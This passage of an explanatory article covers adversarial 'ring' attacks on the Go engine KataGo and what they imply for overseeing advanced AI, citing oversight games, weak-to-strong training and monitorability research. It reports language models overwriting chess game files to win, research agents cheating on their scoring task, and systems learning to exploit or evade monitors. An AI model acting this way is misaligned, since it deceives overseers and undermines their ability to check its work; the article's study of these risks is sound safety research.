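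An attacker's failure at higher visits doesn't show that the engine is safe there, since the ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training an attacker is also unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of processor time, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made the engine look robust, but the ninth attacker later beat the engine versions from all three rounds.

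### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small squares and can relate any two of them directly. If KataGo misjudges rings because information has to travel around them step by step, a transformer might judge them correctly.

They trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch through self-play. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. They estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits, but at that setting it lost 78% of games to a version of the original adversary that they had trained further against it. Without that extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

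Three other results suggest that the transformer shares the convolutional networks' weakness:

- The new attacker also did very well against a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained in the same way.
- In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the engine became stronger.
- The transformer misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 by 11 points, where information doesn't have far to travel. This makes it less likely that a few more layers would have solved the problem.

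The transformer had less than 2% as much training as KataGo's May 2024 network, which seriously limits the experiment. It shows that changing the network is not enough by itself, but a much larger or longer-trained transformer could still be more robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both transformer and convolutional parts defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. According to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network remained vulnerable to ring positions taken from the original attack. An attacker trained against the mixed network would be a harder test.

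### What attack and defence cost

The table gives training compute in GPU-days, meaning days of work by one V100 graphics processor. An attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from, but the last column excludes this.

| Engine attacked | Its training | Attack | Attacker's total | Share of engine's training | New training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
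| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Ring | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth attacker | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Bamboo joints | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Opening passes | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |
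| Transformer | 563 | Ring | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

An attacker who has an earlier adversary can adapt it with little compute relative to the target's own training. The larger-ring attack took 293 GPU-days of new training, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The transformer is an exception only because its own training was so short.

Defending against a known attack takes even less compute than finding it. Over all nine rounds, the engine's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But a defender who wants to train against new attacks has to find them first, while an opponent needs only one that works. At an average of 568 GPU-days per round, finding 100 attacks would take 56,800 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

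None of the engines passed any of the three tests. Amateurs can avoid the fatal blunders almost every time. The successful attackers took less compute to train than their targets, except for the total compute in the transformer's case. Extra search helped the engines less against the strongest attackers than against copies of themselves, although it worked fairly well against the gift and bamboo attacks.

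Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that an engine can train against many more of them. One way is to disturb the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for whole games in which the engine fails. They also suggest updating the engine while opponents are trying to exploit it. The KataGo networks in these experiments stayed fixed, so an opponent could repeat a successful attack indefinitely.

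### Why the weakness survives

For a time, the main suspected cause was the network's convolutional design. A reader of Gleave and colleagues' post thought that training on rings would only move such a weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon". The later attacks fit that prediction, but the transformer lost too, which is evidence against convolution as the main cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had suspected convolution withdrew the idea for this reason.

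KataGo's network was never purely local, either. Wu explains in Go Magic's interview that he had added ways to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Design still matters to some extent. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, warns that a network with only six blocks of layers can't process the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger.

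The network's errors may also depend on what it miscounts. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, argues that counting an eye several times around a ring would be worse than counting a liberty several times. Groups with two or more eyes almost always live, so the network would be nearly certain that the ring was safe. A group with many liberties is less certain to live, because it can still die if it has no eyes and the groups surrounding it have two each.

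Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. An engine that trains only against itself faces an opponent with its own habits and blind spots, so training gives it little incentive to explore rings. But the researchers reached this view mainly by ruling out other explanations, and they say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would be to train the same kind of network against a varied population of opponents and then attack it. They propose such training but haven't tried it on Go.

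Wu's more specific explanation is that self-play produces many ordinary fights between large groups but very few with rings, and the network doesn't transfer enough of what it learns from one to the other. The number of different ring positions is enormous. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be solid or loosely connected, and there may or may not be a race with an outside group, repeated captures, or another ring inside the first. These features alone allow 3 × 3 × 2⁴, or 144, combinations. If the ring and the group inside can each have from one to ten liberties, the number rises to 14,400.

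This fits the pattern of the defences, each of which stopped the attacks it had trained on and failed against a new variation. The nine-round experiment also suggests that the variety of attacks in training matters more than their number. The engine in that experiment played 18% of its training games against ring attacks, compared with a few tenths of a percent for KataGo, but it faced only one attacker's style at a time and still lost to the next.

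More examples of rings would help, but KataGo's need for so many is part of the problem, since people usually understand rings after a few. Both of KataGo's known weaknesses seem to come from rules of thumb that are right in nearly all self-play games. An opponent can deliberately create the rare positions where those rules are wrong.

### KataGo in 2026

In Go Magic's undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the problem fundamentally unsolved, because the network will continue to misjudge some positions with a large enough ring and the right details. Work on known blind spots continued in 2025. According to *Extra Networks*, a popular network trained privately in 2024 may lack later corrections, so two equally strong copies of KataGo may have different weaknesses.

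KataGo has since moved to transformers because they are stronger and more efficient. On 29 July 2026, the developers announced version 1.17.0, the first official release to support transformers, on the project's training site. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. They reported on 15 September that training was going well but that technical problems were probably still limiting the new networks' strength. The training site lists a transformer as the strongest network with a reliable rating.

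Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. They have had far more training than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated, and they may have learned from many more ring positions. But they still learn by self-play, and the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to be immune. Running the old attackers against them would reveal little, because KataGo has repeatedly learned to stop known attackers and then lost to new ones. A useful test would be to train a new attacker against a current network and measure its results at several levels of search, including tens of thousands of visits.

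## What carries over from board games to the oversight of AI

People cite chess and Go both as evidence that humans will fail to oversee advanced AI and as evidence that they can succeed. The pessimistic argument has two premises:

1. Once engines were far stronger than people, people could no longer judge their moves.
2. AI systems will become that much stronger than people at general work, such as programming and research.

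If both are true, people won't be able to judge what AI systems do, and any oversight that relies on their judgement will fail. The hopeful argument also has two premises:

1. People have caught players who secretly used engines, beaten engines with a head start, and beaten them on even terms by exploiting a flaw.
2. Similar methods will work on AI systems that are stronger than the people overseeing them.

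If those are true, a gap in skill doesn't by itself put an AI system beyond human control.

### How strong the premises are

People can still judge some of the moves engines make. Players recognise fortresses that engines misjudge, and they can check a short forced mate or refute a bad move with one good reply. They mostly fail when a move's value depends on a huge number of continuations. So the pessimistic argument about overseeing AI depends on how much of AI's work is equally hard to check.

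The AI safety researcher Jan Leike is fairly optimistic that people can oversee AI on hard tasks. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, with exceptions such as cryptography. A programmer who would never have found a bug can usually confirm it once another program points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. But confirming one bug doesn't show that the rest of the code is sound. Overseers often need to know that nothing is wrong, which is much harder to check.

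AI systems already outperform people on some general tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, describes AI as becoming competitive with human experts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared untrained people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model answered 69% of a varied set of questions correctly, while the people's majority vote was correct on 50%. This gap is still far smaller than the one in chess. The gaps also vary a great deal between tasks, so people may lose the ability to check one kind of work long before another.

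The hopeful argument is right about the record in games, but people rarely managed these feats without machines. Regan's cheating test needs an engine stronger than the players it examines, Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from another program's games, and Shin had studied his long corner sequence with engines. Beating a system is also different from overseeing it. Pelrine could exploit KataGo's error, but the developers still haven't fully removed it, and anyone relying on KataGo's judgement of a ring of stones could be misled.

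### Six differences between games and AI work

**Fixed rules.** A chess engine can only make legal moves, but an AI agent that can run commands may have other ways to win. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that when Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, some overwrote the game's files or used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. This weakens the hopeful argument, because a head start only protects the weaker side if the opponent can't change the board. But fixed rules restrict the weaker side too. Shin couldn't stop the game or forbid KataGo from starting a fight, whereas overseers of an AI system can limit its access, make it work in small steps, or shut it down.

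Some people reasonably compare such safeguards to the extra pieces in an odds game. In chess, we can measure what a knight is worth by playing many games, but nobody has a similar way to measure the value of safeguards. Safeguards may also become less valuable as AI systems get better at working around them, just as an extra knight became less valuable once developers trained engines for odds games.

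Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but AI developers have to express what they want as instructions or as a score. A system can then score well in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this behaviour in models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, increased it substantially, and so did letting the models reason for longer. The usual countermeasures reduced but didn't eliminate it.

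This also counts mainly against the hopeful argument, since an overseer has to ask both whether the system is pursuing the right goal and whether it is doing so competently. But it gives people one advantage, because a client can often see that a finished product isn't what they asked for, even if they could never have built it.

Chess and Go games end with a clear result. Leike called chess "really easy" to evaluate because you can just look at who won. We know that KataGo misjudges rings of stones because it loses games it had rated as almost certain wins. But if someone follows an AI system's advice on economic policy, the effects may take years to appear, and nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Without clear results, overseers can't easily find out which of their methods work.

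Leike suggested a partial substitute in which researchers take a real answer from an AI system, secretly add a subtle flaw to some copies, and test whether overseers can find it. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can compare overseers with and without a given tool. In an experiment he described, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticism written by a language model. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

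The lack of a clear result also weakens the pessimistic argument a little. AlphaZero and KataGo became superhuman through self-play, which depends on knowing the result of each game, so AI systems that learn in a similar way may improve more slowly at work that nobody can score.

**Unlimited replays.** The program that found the cyclic attack played about a million games, and Shin lost his first game before winning the next two. Some failures of AI oversight might be permanent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that "we may only get one chance" to control the first superhuman systems. If oversight must succeed again in every period of length τ, and each time has a probability p of failing for good, the chance of still being in control at time t is

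P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each period carries a 10% risk, the chance of getting through seven periods safely is 48%. Developers can rehearse many dangerous situations in simulations, but the hopeful argument then depends on how closely the simulations match real situations.

Wang and colleagues could train against KataGo for months because their copy of it never learned from its defeats. AI developers are in an even better position with their own models, since they can copy and test them and inspect their internal activations. KataGo played the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but Leike worried that an AI system might learn to recognise which tasks its overseers can't check, and misbehave only on those.

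The same method can also work against overseers. If a fixed program monitors an AI system, and training rewards the system for getting past that program, the system may learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, as the adversary did with KataGo. That adversary was only a beginner at ordinary Go, so a system may learn to get past a monitor more capable than itself. Replacing a human overseer with a stronger program therefore doesn't remove the problem.

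Stockfish gives its best estimate of a position and isn't designed to mislead its user by recommending losing moves. Even so, the players in Lebanon couldn't tell good advice from bad, and deception chess showed how much worse this problem can get when an adviser lies. The closest parallel in games to an AI system that hides its misbehaviour may be a human cheat who uses an engine for one or two moves per game. Statistical tests often miss such a cheat until there are many games to analyse. An AI system that behaved well almost all the time could be just as hard to catch from its record.

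These differences weaken the hopeful argument more, because the methods that worked in games depended on results, replays or an opponent that could act only on the board. The gap in the pessimistic argument is that overseers can often decide what the system may do and in what form it must present its work, instead of having to judge the work as it comes.

### Oversight as a contest with Elo ratings

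Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each language model plays against other models and gets a separate Elo rating for each role. The usual Elo formula then gives the Guard's chance of winning from its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating.

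They also needed a measure of general ability, and used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect the rating in a particular game, E, to depend on general ability, g, in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and E stays at a low value E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, E rises along a straight line: E = E₁ + α(g − g₁).
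- Above g₂, the model has mastered the game, and E stays at a high value.

The slope α measures how much general ability helps in a game. If α is 0.5, a model with 200 more points of general ability is only 100 points better at the game. Even a large lead in general ability can give no advantage in a game that both sides have mastered, such as noughts and crosses.

The researchers tested the curve on a version of Nim. Two players take turns to count upwards, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can only get to 17, 18, 19 or 20. For the same reason, 11, 6 and 1 are winning numbers, so the first player can win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers had language models write programs for this game and played the programs against each other. The ratings were flat for the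 weakest models, rose in the middle, and levelled off once models found the winning method. A few weak models didn't fit the curve well, perhaps because votes for the better answer are an imperfect measure of ability.

They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

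| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid discovery by five villagers, who vote on whom to eliminate | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge who hears two opposing debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious fault in a program that passes its tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

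The result for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a Guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win.

These figures assume that nested oversight uses the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. A single step across a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally able Houdini, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the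 success rate from 9% to 6%.

Backdoor Code was the only game in which general ability helped the Houdini more, because more capable models were better at producing a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect, which is slightly reassuring.

Engels and colleagues calculated the four percentages from lines fitted to single contests and didn't run the whole chain of overseers, so nobody should read them as forecasts. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and the escapes happened only in a story that another model narrated. The models are also well out of date. The most useful finding is that the same gap in general ability can have very different effects depending on the task. Both arguments from games leave this out because they treat the skill gap as a single quantity.

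### Training a strong model with a weak one

Overseers also shape AI systems during training, when they tell a model which answers are good. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the model knows more than its teacher. A small language model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. A much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

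PGR = (student trained by the weak model − weak model) / (student trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model solves 30% of chess puzzles and the student would solve 70% after training on correct answers. If the student solves 46% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has gained 16 of the possible 40 percentage points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the weak model.

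One task was to find the first move in chess puzzles from Lichess. With the smallest teachers, the PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew, so most of the larger models' extra ability went unused. In the example, if a larger student could reach 86% when trained on correct answers but still reached only 46% when trained on the weak model's answers, the PGR would drop to 0.29.

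Training in small steps, through two models of intermediate size, clearly helped on the puzzles. It made little difference on ordinary language tasks, such as judging sentiment, where the PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students even without it. Burns and colleagues had more success on those tasks with a method that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradict the teacher's. For the largest gap between teacher and student, this method raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The results were worst on the task closest to real oversight, predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, where the PGR was usually about 0.1.

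A chess engine can learn from wins and losses, so it doesn't need a weak teacher. The puzzle experiment hid the correct answers from the student to imitate work without clear results. Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem could be harder. Their strong models had read a great deal of text by capable humans and so already had the relevant knowledge, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. Future models may also understand people well enough to copy their overseers' mistakes easily.

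Later theory supports parts of this account. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models the student as having relevant knowledge from earlier training, which the weak teacher's labels bring out. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a moderate number of labels can work better than a very large one. With enough labels, the student may learn to copy its teacher, including the teacher's errors. If that holds for human teachers, collecting more human judgements won't make up for the mistakes in them.

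In April 2026 AI agents made much faster progress on the problem than people had. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, look for better ways to train a pair of small models (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on code (0.47), according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But one of the agents' top methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system.

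The problem suited the agents because, like a game, it gave them a score for every attempt and let them try as often as they liked. They also cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer without using its teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see whether they worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that most problems in AI safety have no such objective score, and that future agents' ideas may be much harder for people to verify.

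### How well people and models oversee current systems

Xu and colleagues studied whether people can correct an AI system that usually outperforms them. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The researchers used people's confidence and the model's to decide whose answer to accept, but this raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. As with centaurs in later freestyle chess, any human contribution was hard to detect in the results.

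They also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mostly from questions on which the model's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting a question into smaller parts helped with some tasks but not with detecting deception.

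*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each item. These answers were right on 62.5% of the items, and a Sonnet model from Anthropic was right on 65.3%. The gap was small partly because the researchers had left out tasks that models already do well.

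People and the model often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe could reach 78% accuracy. None of the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried came close to that figure. Even when the best rule was chosen afterwards for each set-up, combining the two was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the people or the model alone.

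People were less useful as a check on the AI when it helped them. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on items where Sonnet was right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so the problem didn't show in the total. Help from a Gemini model, which split the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect. People also recognised only 81 to 85% of the detailed unsafe plans with help, compared with 90% without it. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, and the participants were paid online workers, so experts might do better.

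The study also gives a reason to keep people involved. Sonnet and Gemini had more mistakes in common with each other than either had with the people. A second model is therefore a less independent check than it seems, as with Stockfish and Leela.

Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another, because agents produce too much work for people to read. *UK AISI's Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warned in May 2026 that this could become harder, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December its own tests of new models supported that warning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that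 many of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Chess and Go players never had this problem, because they could see every move an engine made, however strong it became.
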